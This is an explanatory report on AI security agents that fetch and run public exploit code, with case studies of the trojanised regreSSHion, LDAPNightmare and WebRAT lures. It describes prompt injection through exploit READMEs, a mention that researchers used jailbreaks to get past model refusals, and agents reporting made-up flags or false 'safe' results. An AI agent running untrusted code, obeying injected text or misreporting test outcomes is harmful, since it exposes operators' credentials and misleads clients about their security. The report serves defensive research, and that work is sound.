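# AI security agents that download and run public exploit code to confirm vulnerabilities

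## How an agent confirms a vulnerability with published exploit code

An AI security agent is a language model that tests computer systems for weaknesses, working in steps with tools such as web search, a file system and a command line. To check whether a machine has a publicly known weakness, some agents download published attack code and run it against the machine. If the attack works, the machine is vulnerable. Human testers have long used the same method. But the code comes from strangers, some of whom publish fake attack code to infect the computers of people who run it. An agent that runs such code can give an attacker control of its operator's machine.

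The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly known software vulnerabilities. According to its *Terminology*, a CVE ID uniquely identifies one vulnerability, and authorised organisations assign the IDs and write the corresponding records. Each ID contains a year and a number, as in CVE-2024-6387. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to do something on the target, such as run commands. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) distinguishes exploits from proofs of concept, which may show much less. If a flaw lets a program write past the memory set aside for it, a proof of concept might only corrupt the memory, while a full exploit would run the attacker's own code. In everyday use, however, "proof-of-concept exploit", or PoC, covers any code published to show that a vulnerability can be exploited.

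Confirming a vulnerability means showing by test that a particular machine can be exploited. Clients expect this of penetration testers, the specialists they pay to attack their systems. El Yadmani and colleagues write that a tester must not only find a vulnerable system but also demonstrate that the flaw can be exploited there.

### Why the version number is not enough

CVE-2024-6387, a flaw in OpenSSH, illustrates why a live test is useful. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in remotely to Linux servers. The security company Qualys disclosed the flaw in its advisory *regreSSHion* (2024), which lists the affected versions as 8.5p1 up to, but not including, 9.8p1. An OpenSSH server sends its version to anyone who connects, so a scanner could simply check whether that version is in the affected range, but the result would often be wrong.

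Checking the version number isn't enough to confirm that a server is vulnerable, partly because its configuration also matters. An OpenSSH server gives each client a fixed time to log in, 120 seconds by default. When the time runs out, a timeout routine calls functions that are unsafe to call at that moment, and an attacker who times the last packet correctly can run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine. Setting the time limit to 0 turns off the timeout and makes the flaw unreachable without changing the version number, but Ubuntu's *What you need to know about regreSSHion* warns that attackers can then tie up all the login slots.

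Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, uses "backporting" to mean taking a security fix from the newest release of a program and applying it to the older release that customers already run. Customers get the fix without new features that might break something. *USN-6859-1 OpenSSH vulnerability* (Barbosa, 2024) lists fixed Ubuntu packages with the upstream versions 8.9p1, 9.3p1 and 9.6p1, all of which fall in the "vulnerable" range. Only the package revision at the end of the longer version string distinguishes a fixed machine from an unfixed one. Red Hat warns that scanners that check only version numbers produce false positives for this reason. It also publishes machine-readable advisories that let scanners account for backported fixes, so running an exploit is not the only way to check whether a machine has been fixed.

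An exploit may also need conditions that the target does not meet. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) calls these preconditions, and they include things like a particular library version or a certain level of user privilege. The OpenSSH flaw is exploitable on Linux systems that use the glibc system library, but not on OpenBSD, another operating system, because its logging function is safer. Qualys also noticed that the flaw is not exploitable on Ubuntu 24.04 because an unrelated patch changed how the login service starts, which a version table would not have shown.

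A failed exploit is only weak evidence that a machine is safe, even though a successful one is strong evidence that it is vulnerable. Qualys, for example, needed about 10,000 attempts on average to hit the right moment, and six to eight hours to get root access on a 32-bit Debian system. It had no finished exploit for 64-bit machines when it published. If an agent runs such code for ten minutes and nothing happens, the test provides almost no information about whether the machine is vulnerable.

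### The work, step by step

*From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a paper on language models in penetration testing, divides exploiting a known vulnerability into three steps: match the service's version to a known exploit, deploy the code, and confirm that it produced a shell (a command line on the target) or ran a command. In practice, each step involves several smaller tasks, and in nearly all of them the agent relies on material written by someone outside the operator's organisation.

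The agent first scans the target to see which services respond, and reads the identifying text each one returns. Whoever runs the target controls that text and can alter or hide the version. The agent then matches the service to CVEs. Outsiders write the CVE records and the web pages that the records link to. Most of these people are honest, but their records can still be misleading. Lotfi and colleagues, who built a system that recreates attacks from CVE records, found significant inconsistencies in the descriptions.

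Strangers gain most of their influence over an agent when it searches for exploit code. The agent may search the web, curated collections such as Exploit-DB, and the code-hosting site GitHub. El Yadmani and colleagues note that GitHub's keyword search looks at a repository's name, its description and its README (the text file that introduces the project), all of which the publisher writes. Anyone can therefore make a repository appear in agents' GitHub searches for a given CVE by putting the CVE's number in the repository's name. The repository will often have few competitors, since the same researchers found GitHub repositories for only 3.3% of the CVEs from 2016 to 2024.

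Choosing among the results is hardly safer, because GitHub does not vet exploits. Human testers tend to judge a repository by its stars, forks and watchers, which measure popularity and can come from accounts the publisher owns. An agent can also read the code to decide whether a repository holds a relevant exploit, as the research agent in *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does. But a repository can hold a relevant exploit and still be unsafe to run.

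Most exploits need other software packages, which the agent installs next. The repository's author chooses these packages, and each may require more, called transitive dependencies. The outsiders involved at this stage therefore include the maintainers of every package in the chain, and a package can run its own code during installation, before the exploit starts. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TermiAgent, a system built at Fudan University that handles this stage on a large scale. TermiAgent searched GitHub by CVE number and kept 2,185 repositories. A language model then read each repository's code, comments and documentation and wrote instructions for building a container, a packaged environment that holds a program and everything it needs. The process produced 1,378 ready-to-run exploits without human involvement, taking an average of 33 to 84 seconds each,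 depending on the type.

Before running the exploit, the agent has to fill in the target's address, the port, and perhaps the address the target should connect back to. Mai and colleagues found that public exploits follow no common convention for these parameters and often lack proper documentation, so the agent works them out from the README and the comments, which the publisher also wrote. It then runs the code with its account's permissions on the test machine. If the run fails, the agent reads the error message, which the publisher may also have written, then changes the code or installs something and tries again.

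Last, the agent interprets the output and writes its report. A script can print "target is vulnerable" without having contacted the target. The agent gets better evidence by checking for an effect itself, such as by running a command whose output only the target could supply. Lotfi and colleagues use a similar check. They work out an attack's post-conditions (the state the system should be in afterwards) in advance and generate tests for them. If an agent skips such a check, its operator will decide what to patch based on the exploit author's unverified claim.

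### Three kinds of failure

The most urgent risk is a trojanised exploit, which also attacks the test machine of the person or agent running it. It may install an infostealer, which collects credentials and files and sends them to the attacker, or a remote access trojan, which lets the attacker run commands on the infected machine. El Yadmani and colleagues estimate that roughly 2.5% of the repositories they collected contained such code, and they call this estimate conservative. Some trojanised exploits also work as advertised, so the agent gets a correct result and neither it nor its operator has any reason to look further.

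Exploit code can also damage the target without anyone intending harm. The post-conditions that Lotfi and colleagues list include program crashes and spikes in processor use, and a successful test for vulnerabilities of that type causes an outage. An exploit meant to open a shell may also disrupt the target in the process. The regreSSHion exploit, for example, repeatedly fills all 100 of the server's slots for unfinished logins for hours, and an administrator who tried to log in during the test would probably have trouble. Such disruption matters a great deal on a hospital's live server but hardly at all on a copy of the system.

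The remaining failure, probably the most common, is a wrong answer. CVE-2025-55182, known as React2Shell, is a flaw in the widely used web software React Server Components that became public on 3 December 2025. VulnCheck, a company that reviews exploits by hand before adding them to its database, described the first published exploit code as almost entirely useless and AI-generated. A working exploit appeared only on the afternoon of 4 December. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 GitHub exploits and blocked 127. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* describes nearly 145 public exploits of varying quality amid many fakes. An agent that tested a server on the first day would very likely have run code that could not work on any machine, and might then have reported the server as safe.

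Agents add errors of their own. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source penetration-testing agents on the same practice targets, each hiding a "flag", a string of text that proves a break-in. Eight of the 13 reported a made-up flag at least once, in some cases because the agent mistook a similar-looking string for the real one. Replacing the original model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. Newer models may do better, but Peng and colleagues regard the problem as structural. Agents also failed to confirm real vulnerabilities. On a target with a known CVE, about 57% of the runs named the right CVE but failed to build a working attack. Supplying outside knowledge often made the agents worse, and it helped reliably only when it included validated exploit scripts for the specific vulnerability, which helps explain why agents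 look for other people's code.

### Why malware scanners fit exploits poorly

An agent can scan the download for malware as a precaution, but El Yadmani and colleagues argue that conventional detection would treat every exploit as malicious. Antivirus tools look for known malicious files and for suspicious behaviour, such as opening a remote shell or raising the program's own privileges, and legitimate exploits behave this way too. A trojanised exploit differs from a legitimate one in which machine it attacks, though the two can share most of their code. The legitimate exploit opens a shell on the target and connects it to the tester, while the trojanised one opens a shell on the test machine and connects it to somebody else.

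The researchers submitted 375 compiled programs to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. The programs came from a sample of repositories that the researchers' own tool had flagged. VirusTotal marked 172 as malicious, and an experienced analyst reviewed the evidence and confirmed 16 of those. Most of the rest were probably false alarms of the kind that hacking tools and compiled exploits trigger. An agent that refused everything VirusTotal flagged would reject a lot of harmless code, but one that had learned to ignore the warnings would eventually run one of the 16.

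A public internet address written into exploit code is suspicious, because an exploit's author cannot know in advance which machine a tester will attack. But an attacker can disguise the address, and checking it becomes less reliable over time. A server that received stolen data in 2020 may look harmless in 2025.

### What changes when an agent does the work

Matching human testers' caution is a low standard. El Yadmani and colleagues cite an experiment by the security researcher Curtis Brazzell, who published harmless decoy exploits and found that a remarkable number of people ran them unchecked. An agent takes the same risk faster and more often. If it picked repositories at random and 2.5% were trojanised, it would more likely than not have downloaded at least one after 28 downloads. Agents do not pick at random, and whether they do better or worse than chance depends on how well they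 judge what they read.

An agent may also hold more secrets that could be stolen than a human tester's laptop does. It usually needs an access key to reach its language model, and operators may give it passwords for the systems under test or for their cloud accounts.

An agent that reads an exploit repository is exposed to prompt injection: text placed in the material so that the agent acts on it as if it were an instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with real permissions that an outsider can manipulate into misusing them. Exploit repositories make the confusion worse because the agent has to follow the README to work out how to run the exploit, so it cannot simply ignore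 every instruction in the repository. Operators cannot count on the model's own caution either. Lotfi and colleagues found that public models refused to write exploit code, and used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around such refusals.

Operators have three main controls. Source restriction limits the agent to a reviewed exploit collection such as Metasploit. Metasploit had a React2Shell module by 5 December, according to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), but Mai and colleagues found that it covers only about half as many remotely exploitable CVEs as GitHub. In a review, a person or program reads the code and its dependencies before the run and looks for anything that an exploit for that CVE doesn't need to do. Isolation means running the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no credentials and an outbound network rule that allows connections only to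 the target. This protects the operator's other systems, but it doesn't protect the target or make the result more reliable.

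## PentestAgent: a research agent that finds and runs public exploits

PentestAgent finds published exploits and runs them against a target without help from a person. Shen and colleagues released it in November 2024, and their paper appeared at the ASIA CCS security conference in August 2025. Several agents share the work of gathering information about the target, analysing its vulnerabilities and exploiting them. They use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the language model's prompt. This helps with recent vulnerabilities, since a model cannot have learned about exploits published after its training ended. According to a comparison by Mai and colleagues, PentestAgent needs only the target's IP address to start.

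A search for one vulnerability can return several repositories. PentestAgent ranks them by its confidence in each and by how well each matches the application version on the target. An execution agent then fills in any missing parameters and runs the code.

Neither ranking criterion does much to keep out trojanised exploits. A trojanised copy of a working exploit matches the application's version as well as the original does, and could rank higher if the attacker writes a clearer README.

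Shen and colleagues reported strong results for task completion and efficiency, but those results are now dated. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present CHECKMATE, a newer system from some of the same researchers. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which they considered the state of the art. CHECKMATE improved benchmark success rates by more than 20% and cut time and cost by more than half.

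### One exploit from search to execution

*Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing* (Kobayashi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025) lists the commands that a similar agent generated during a test on BoardLight, an easy practice machine on the training site Hack The Box. GPT-4o planned the attack and wrote the commands, and a person decided whether to run each one.

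The agent began with a port scan and found a remote login service and a web server. Its first plan covered only the login service, but it added the web server after reviewing the plan. It then found a second website on the same machine, running version 17.0.0 of Dolibarr, a program that businesses use to manage customers and accounts.

Next, the agent ran three web searches, one for CVEs affecting that version of Dolibarr, one for exploits on GitHub, and one for entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. It chose a GitHub repository whose name, "Exploit-for-Dolibarr-17.0.0-CVE-2023-30253", contains every word of the agent's GitHub query.

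The agent downloaded the repository and set the test machine to listen for an incoming connection. It then had to run a Python script from the repository with five parameters: the target's address, a username, a password, the test machine's address and the port it was listening on. The agent's first version of the command had placeholders for the username and password. It later used error messages and information it had looked up to replace both with "admin".

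Kobayashi and colleagues found that the agent made several errors on tasks that took more than one command, such as downloading an exploit from GitHub and running it. It recovered by searching the web, reading material such as README files and rewriting its commands.

The human reviewer offered limited protection against a trojanised exploit. Kobayashi and colleagues included human review because language models make things up, and because some commands need root access or could damage the system. The reviewer saw each command and the agent's explanation of it. But the command that ran the exploit was a single line naming a script, and it would have looked the same if the script had contained an infostealer. The paper describes no step for inspecting the downloaded code or checking who published it.

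Later in the test, the agent downloaded a second exploit, for CVE-2022-37706, to get root access. This flaw is in Enlightenment, a graphical desktop for Linux, and exploiting it requires an account on the vulnerable machine, so the agent copied the script to the target and ran it there. In a real penetration test, the target would belong to the client, and a trojanised script would infect the client's system however well the operator had isolated the machine running the agent.

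### PTHelper leaves the last step to a person

*PTHelper* (Casado de Gracia and Sánchez-Macián, 2024) describes an open-source tool that automates almost every step before running an exploit. PTHelper scans the target, lists the CVEs that may affect each open port and downloads matching exploits from Exploit-DB. It detects each exploit's programming language and compiles the code if necessary, using any compilation options specified in the exploit file. It then gives the tester a list of the exploits and their locations. PTHelper uses a language model only after these steps, to help write the report.

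Casado de Gracia and Sánchez-Macián give two reasons for not running the exploits automatically. An exploit might accidentally take the target offline, and some exploits need changes first, such as entering the target's address and port. Agents can now fill in parameters themselves, so the second reason is weaker, but an exploit could still take the target offline.

Neither reason is about malware, but having a person run the exploit also helps guard against it, because the tester can read the code first. PTHelper also shows whether the Exploit-DB community has validated an exploit. This is more informative than a GitHub star count, but the tester still has to decide what to do with the information.

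Reading the code would slow the test considerably. In PTHelper's trial on three deliberately vulnerable machines, finding and preparing the exploits took one to two minutes per machine. Each machine had more than 20 findings, so a tester who spent ten minutes reading one exploit for each would need over three hours per machine. Reading only the exploits worth running would take much less time, but most of that saving disappears if the agent tries one exploit after another.

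### Running an exploit and reading it

An agent can also use a published exploit without running it. It can read the code to learn which request triggers the vulnerability, then write and send that request itself. Malware in the published code then runs only if the agent copies it into its own version. Prompt injection remains a risk because the agent still reads the publisher's text.

TermiAgent, the Fudan University system that turns GitHub repositories into ready-to-run exploits, uses both approaches. Mai and colleagues sorted the repositories into three types. For 123 "packet-based" exploits, which apparently work by sending particular network messages, and 113 exploits that consist of commands, TermiAgent produces only a short manual for the agent to follow. With the second type, the agent may still run the publisher's command. The remaining 1,825 (89%) are scripts, for which TermiAgent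 builds a container and the agent runs the publisher's code.

TermiAgent successfully wrote a manual for 94% of the packet-based exploits, but produced both a manual and a working container for only 64% of the scripts. These figures measure only preparation, and a prepared exploit might still fail against a target.

Reference material can also mislead an agent. In tests by Peng and colleagues, three of six agents scored significantly better without their collections of reference material, with Cruiser improving from 42 to 57. The main problem was that the retrieved material often didn't fit the target.

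### Agents that use public exploits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have put far more work into agents that attack systems than into agents that examine existing exploits. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, cites 34 works on penetration testing and related simulated attacks, but only one on analysing existing exploits, which was meant to help develop defences. Some penetration-testing agents may also check exploits as a minor step that the survey did not count.

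TermiAgent is the clearest recent example of an agent that runs strangers' code on a large scale. Using the language model Qwen3-30B, it broke into 118 of 230 test machines, but only 83 when Mai and colleagues removed its packaged GitHub exploits. An operator who banned GitHub exploits from such an agent could therefore miss a substantial share of the vulnerabilities it would otherwise confirm.

Mai and colleagues chose their exploits from 6,514 candidates on GitHub. They removed those that needed a person to operate them or that targeted Windows, then dropped any repository that TermiAgent could not turn into a working container. All of these filters select for code that is easy to run automatically, and a trojanised exploit could pass every one. Mai and colleagues likewise present the containers as a way to make the exploits run reliably.

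Even after this selection, many of the exploits failed. Mai and colleagues picked one repository at random for each of 30 CVEs and tried the packaged exploit on a machine known to be vulnerable, and about 63% worked. When they left the exploits' code dependencies out of the packaging instructions, none worked. An operator therefore can't avoid the risk from dependencies by refusing to install them and still expect the exploits to work.

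The researchers ran their experiments on isolated servers, restricted access to the exploits, logged all activity and had security professionals review the logs. Anyone using TermiAgent elsewhere would have to recreate these precautions. The language models added almost no further protection, since only GPT-5 ever refused a task, and it did so in just 11 of 1,150 tests. Such refusals would mainly protect the target, because a model that is willing to attack may still fail to notice malware in the exploit.

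vxcontrol's *PentAGI*, an open-source penetration-testing agent, has the tools to do the same thing. It can search Sploitus, a search engine for exploits and hacking tools, and it chooses and carries out the steps of a test on its own. Its feature list doesn't mention downloading an exploit and running it as a separate step, but an agent with these abilities could do so whenever it seemed useful.

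PentAGI runs its operations inside Docker containers, which its developers describe as complete isolation. For production use, however, they strongly recommend moving the containers to a separate server to keep untrusted code off the main system. This is sensible because, in the single-machine setup, the main system holds the operator's access keys for language models and search services, and PentAGI's main service runs as root so that it can manage the containers. An exploit that escaped its container could do a lot of damage. To use a separate server, the operator needs a second machine and some extra configuration.

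PentAGI's other supervision features mostly deal with efficiency. An optional monitor, off by default, intervenes when the agent repeats an action or makes many tool calls. It may suggest looking for an established solution instead of inventing a new one. This is reasonable advice for a stuck agent, but it could also lead the agent to a stranger's exploit.

*AutoPentest* (2025) describes an autonomous agent built on GPT-4o and tested on three Hack The Box machines. Its prompt includes an instruction to attack only the specified target. If the model follows it, this protects other people's systems from the agent, but it doesn't control what a downloaded program does once it is running. The paper lists better safeguards for fully autonomous operation as future research.

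PentestGPT shows how quickly human involvement has declined. The original 2024 version needed a person to carry out its suggestions. According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026), the current version directs a coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, through the whole test without human involvement.

General coding agents are already good at this work. Peng and colleagues gave Claude Code and a similar agent, Kimi CLI, only minimal instructions, and both outscored most of the 13 specialised agents in the same study. A coding agent doesn't need a dedicated exploit-search feature, because downloading a repository and running a script are ordinary programming tasks. It is therefore hard to say how common the practice is, since an agent may run a public exploit during a test even if its documentation never mentions them. To prevent this, an operator has to restrict what the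 agent can reach.

The project's README, *PentestGPT Agent*, supports running the tool only in an isolated, disposable environment containing only authorised targets and the credentials needed for the language model. This is stricter than PentAGI's recommendation, but those credentials are also valuable to an attacker. PentestGPT's Docker image includes both coding agents and saves their login tokens in storage volumes so the user logs in only once. A trojanised exploit running in the same container might read the tokens and send them to an attacker. Deleting the container would not invalidate stolen tokens, so the operator would also have to revoke them.

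## The fake regreSSHion and LDAPNightmare exploits

In July 2024 and January 2025, attackers published trojanised exploits for two much-discussed vulnerabilities. Researchers analysed both in enough detail to work out what an agent would have encountered at each step. The attackers targeted people, and none of the published analyses mentions an infected AI agent, so any account of what would have happened to an agent is an inference from how such agents work.

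### The empty regreSSHion exploit

Qualys disclosed regreSSHion on 1 July 2024 without publishing an exploit. By 3 July, so many people had asked about a file named 7etsuo-regreSSHion.c that Qualys (2024) replied on a public mailing list, calling it "essentially empty code". Its section for setting up the encrypted connection did nothing, and a finished exploit would have to be much longer. Qualys had not checked whether the file was safe to compile and run.

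People copied the file even though the code didn't work. On 28 July, Solar Designer (2024), a security researcher who posts under that name, still knew of no public exploit but had seen copies of the file in many GitHub repositories. Most of the copiers didn't acknowledge the source, and a few had written Python scripts to run it. Securelist's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q3 2024*, a report from the security company Kaspersky, counts around 105 fake regreSSHion projects and no working exploit.

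An agent that searched for an exploit that summer would have found many candidates, but none that could confirm the vulnerability. Reading the code first might not have helped. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-6387*, a page in an online index of exploits, lists 104 public exploits for the flaw. A language model called devstral-2 classified them in February 2026 and labelled many as working, usually with 90% or 95% confidence. Someone may have published a working exploit since 2024, but some of the labels are hard to believe. One entry gives its target as OpenSSH 9.8p1, the version that fixed the flaw. Another is labelled "reliable", although the attack depends on precise timing and nearly every attempt fails.

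### The archive with malware in it

The non-working code was soon used as bait. Kaspersky's *Attack on cybersecurity researchers* (2024), published on 5 July, describes an archive that someone was distributing on the social network X, which contained a slightly edited copy of non-working code, some scripts and several malicious programs. According to the accompanying story, a server was using a working regreSSHion exploit to attack a list of addresses, and the archive held the exploit, the list and the payload for anyone who wanted to investigate.

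One of the scripts, written in Python, only simulated attacks on the listed addresses and started a program named "exploit" on the user's own machine. That program saved malicious code in the folder for tasks that Linux runs every hour, and fetched more malware from a remote server. It also wrote a copy of itself into `ls`, the standard command for listing files, so the malware ran again whenever someone used it. Kaspersky describes a persistent downloader, not an infostealer, though the attacker could have used it to install one.

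Kaspersky believes the attackers expected researchers to switch off their security software before handling an obviously hostile exploit, then watch the traffic between the exploit and the vulnerable server. An agent confirming a vulnerability also focuses on the target, where it finds its evidence, and has little reason to examine the test machine running the exploit.

Vlad O and Daniel C (2024), two researchers at the bank Santander, looked more closely at a lure of this kind in *The Wild West of Proof of Concept Exploit Code (PoC)*. They described a web server offering exploit code, a Python script, an address list and a large set of compiled programs. They identified the malware as a heavily modified version of CHAOS, an openly available remote access trojan, and named it HESIOD.

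To stay on the machine, HESIOD copied itself to several system folders under different names, altered about 30 startup scripts and scheduled itself to run every minute. It also redefined common commands, including those that list files, running processes and open connections, to hide its own processes from their output. It appeared to look up its control server through encrypted web traffic, which is harder for network monitoring to spot than an ordinary address lookup.

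*The poem of Kaiji*, a follow-up by Vlad O and Daniel C, revised the CHAOS identification after comparing the same file with a 2023 sample of Kaiji and finding the two very similar. Kaiji is a botnet program that puts infected machines under an attacker's control, mainly to flood other people's servers with traffic. It can also run commands that the attacker sends. Kaiji has a descendant that is also named Chaos, which may explain the first identification. Vlad O and Daniel C found it strange that anyone would aim a flooding tool at security researchers, and suspected that the attackers wanted the ability to run commands.

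### Whether the two reports describe one campaign

The two lures are very probably related. Both used the same story and combined an edited copy of the non-working code with a list of addresses and a Python script that launched a program named "exploit". The malware in both interfered with `ls`. Kaspersky's detection names for the archive include a denial-of-service program for Linux, which is consistent with Kaiji.

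There is also a plausible explanation for why the lure appeared in two places. According to Solar Designer, who relied partly on his memory of social media posts, someone scanned the internet for SSH servers from the address that hosted the web server. Administrators who noticed the scans and looked up the address would have found what seemed to be an attacker's toolkit. The file list that Vlad O and Daniel C published includes several copies of the server's index page, each sorted differently. Download tools create such copies when they save a whole web folder. Somebody may well have copied the folder, packed it into an archive and shared it on X in good faith.

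Matching file hashes (digital fingerprints) would settle the question, but Kaspersky's post contains none. The accounts also differ on one technical point, as Kaspersky found that the malware had overwritten `ls` itself, while the Santander researchers found a script that redefined the command.

Another security company, Veriti, took the same kind of server at face value. Its post, republished by Security Boulevard as *RegreSSHion CVE-2024-6387* (2024), announced active exploitation of regreSSHion and speculated about state-sponsored hackers. Veriti should have doubted this, given its own figures. Many of the supposed victims ran OpenSSH versions 6.4 to 8.2, too old to have the reintroduced bug, and only 352 of the 3,907 addresses that a researcher checked were vulnerable. Veriti also linked the control server to Agent Tesla, an infostealer, as the Santander researchers did for theirs.

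The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the internet company Akamai had made the same mistake as Veriti, wrongly describing a circulating regreSSHion exploit as real on 3 July. An agent that searched the web for a second opinion that week could have found a reputable company describing a fake exploit as real.

### An agent with the regreSSHion archive

An agent might scan a machine, read an affected OpenSSH version from its greeting and look for an exploit. If it searches only GitHub, it will probably download one of the empty copies and waste some time, but if it can search the whole web, it may follow a link to the archive or the server.

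The Python script would look helpful to an agent. It read addresses from a file and ran the "exploit" program against the SSH port of each one, ten at a time, so the agent would only have to replace the list with the target's address. The agent would need to do this anyway to stay within its permission to test, because the list contained 2.6 million addresses, according to the Santander researchers.

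The agent could have seen several warning signs without running anything:

- Two of the source files were empty, and a comment in another marked the place where the attack code still had to go.
- The program that the script launched was already compiled, with no complete source code from which anyone could have built it.
- Ten programs had names of different processor types, including ones common in routers. An exploit runs on the test machine, so it needs only one.
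- Another script downloaded programs, gave every user full access to them, ran them and deleted them.

Qualys's warning about the original code was also public by then. The agent could have avoided infection without analysing the compiled program by refusing to run any program without matching source code, although this rule would also exclude some legitimate exploits.

Kaspersky doesn't describe what the simulated attack printed. If it printed a success message, an agent that trusted the output would report the server as vulnerable, while one that checked for a shell on the target would report a failed attempt. The test machine is infected either way, and neither report would be likely to mention the infection.

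The agent would then probably make matters worse by continuing its work, because agents list files constantly and each use of the altered `ls` would start the malware again. If the agent became suspicious and checked the running processes, it might get falsified results. However, it might avoid these effects where a human would not, because Bash, a common Linux shell, normally ignores commands redefined in this way when a program issues them.

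Many of these changes require root access. Running the agent under an ordinary account would have kept the malware out of the startup scripts, but the malware could still have run and read anything the agent could read.

### The real LDAPNightmare exploit crashes the target

LDAP is the protocol that Windows machines use to look up users and computers in a company's directory. Domain controllers are the servers that hold this directory and check logins. On 10 December 2024, Microsoft fixed two LDAP flaws. CVE-2024-49112 lets an attacker run code, and CVE-2024-49113 lets an attacker crash the server. In *LDAPNightmare*, Yair and Morag (2025) published the first exploit for the crash flaw on 1 January. They work at SafeBreach, a company that sells security testing.

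Their exploit makes the Windows server contact the test machine. The test machine sends the server a request to look up a domain the tester owns. The server does this through DNS, the internet's usual system for finding addresses, and the response lists the test machine as that domain's directory server. The server then finds the test machine on the local network and sends it an LDAP request. The test machine replies with a message containing a number that Windows uses as a position in a table. The table doesn't exist at that point, so Windows tries to read from an invalid address. This crashes LSASS, the process that handles logins, and forces the server to restart.

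A successful confirmation therefore causes an outage. Yair and Morag nevertheless offer the exploit to organisations as a way to check that their servers are protected. Woodruff, the chief identity architect at the security company Semperis, objects that this means "knowingly crashing DCs" and advises against it on a live directory. An agent could cause an outage even by running a genuine exploit from a reputable company for its suggested purpose.

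An agent might not notice that the exploit had worked, because a crash looks much like a lost connection from the test machine. Agents tend to retry after an error, and the next attempt would crash the server again once it had restarted. An agent working through a list of domain controllers could stop everyone in the company from logging in. Woodruff explains how to recognise the crash from two entries in the Windows event log, but an agent testing from outside usually can't read that log.

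An agent could also confuse the two CVE numbers, as people did when SafeBreach's exploit came out (Bonhomme, 2025, *PoC LDAPNightmare*). The code-execution flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, while the crash flaw has 7.5 (Arghire, *Infostealer Masquerades as PoC Code Targeting Recent LDAP Vulnerability*). An agent that starts with the most severe flaw could run the crash exploit by mistake, look for a command shell, find none and report that the attack had failed, even though it had just crashed the server.

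The exploit can also fail on a vulnerable server. It works only if the server's DNS service can reach the internet, and in SafeBreach's set-up the test machine is on the server's local network. If either condition fails, an unpatched server keeps running and looks patched.

For this flaw, checking for the December update is a good substitute for running the exploit. Yair and Morag verified that the update stops their exploit, and Semperis confirmed in its own tests that it protects against the flaw. Woodruff provides a script that looks for the update on every domain controller. The script needs privileged access to each machine, and a trojanised exploit could steal that access if the agent ran one later. The script also looks for the wrong update on Windows Server 2016, one that differs from the update in the article's own table, so it would list patched servers as unpatched. That error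 would waste an administrator's time, but crashing a live domain controller would be far worse.

Operators can reasonably forbid agents from running denial-of-service exploits on live systems. They would lose some certainty, since checking whether the update is installed can't show that the server would crash. If they need that certainty, they can test the exploit on a copy of the server, but this takes longer, and the copy may differ in a setting the exploit depends on.

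### The fake LDAPNightmare repository

The fake appeared within weeks of the real exploit. Trend Micro found a GitHub repository that seemed to be a fork, or linked copy, of the original. Someone had replaced its Python files with a single Windows program, poc.exe, compressed with UPX, a tool that makes programs smaller and harder to inspect.

When run, the program put a script written in PowerShell, Windows' built-in command language, in the temporary files folder and ran it. This script created a scheduled job that ran a second, encoded script, which downloaded a third from Pastebin, a public site for sharing text. The code that stole data was therefore never in the repository, so a reviewer who read every file there would not have seen it.

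The Pastebin script first uploaded the machine's public internet address to the attacker by FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. It then collected the following, compressed it and sent it to an external FTP server:

- details of the computer
- the list of running processes
- lists of what was in the Downloads, Recent, Documents and Desktop folders
- network addresses and network adapters
- installed updates.

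Trend Micro's list includes no passwords or file contents, but a security tester's folders can reveal the names of clients and projects, and an attacker can see from the list of updates which flaws remain open on the machine. An outbound network rule that allowed only the target would have blocked the Pastebin download and the upload.

The repository would have looked like an ordinary match to an agent, because it concerned the right CVE and seemed to be a fork of the right source. The obvious warning sign was the program that had replaced the Python files. The agent could also have compared the fork with the original and found that someone had removed the entire exploit. Better still, it could have followed the link in SafeBreach's own article to the original. Trend Micro recommends checking who owns a repository, how it has changed, and whether it has suspiciously few stars or contributors.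 These checks work for a crude replacement like this one, but they would be less effective against malware hidden in dependencies.

Many agents would have been safe because they work on Linux, which can't run a Windows program directly. But an agent that tries to fix every error might have installed software to run the program anyway, or moved the file to a Windows machine. Operators who test Windows networks may well use a Windows test machine, where the program would have run.

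Trend Micro does not describe any part of the program as attacking LDAP, so the target would presumably have kept running, as a patched server does when attacked with the real exploit. An agent would then probably have reported the server as protected. If the server was unpatched, its owner would have left it open to the real exploit while the attacker received a description of the test machine.

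A control test would catch this kind of wrong answer. The operator keeps a server known to be vulnerable, and the agent tries each exploit on it first. If the exploit has no effect there, its failure on the real target isn't evidence that the target is safe. The test requires an extra machine and adds time for each exploit. It makes the result more reliable but doesn't prevent infection, since a trojanised exploit runs during the control test too.

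### WebRAT and machine-written repositories

By late 2025, attackers were preparing their repositories with much more care. Securelist's *From cheats to exploits* (2025) describes a campaign that had spread the malware WebRAT through GitHub since at least September. The attackers had previously hidden WebRAT in game cheats and pirated software. Now they presented it as exploits for recent vulnerabilities, only some of which had public exploits. Kaspersky's researchers list 15 repositories with CVE numbers in their names, covering ten CVEs.

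Each description explained the vulnerability, listed the affected systems, gave instructions for installing and using the exploit, and ended with advice on protection. The researchers concluded that AI had written the text, because the structure was typical of AI-generated reports and the advice was nearly the same in every repository. An agent could prefer a fake with such a description to a poorly documented genuine exploit. An agent that opened only one repository would also miss the repetition that exposed the campaign.

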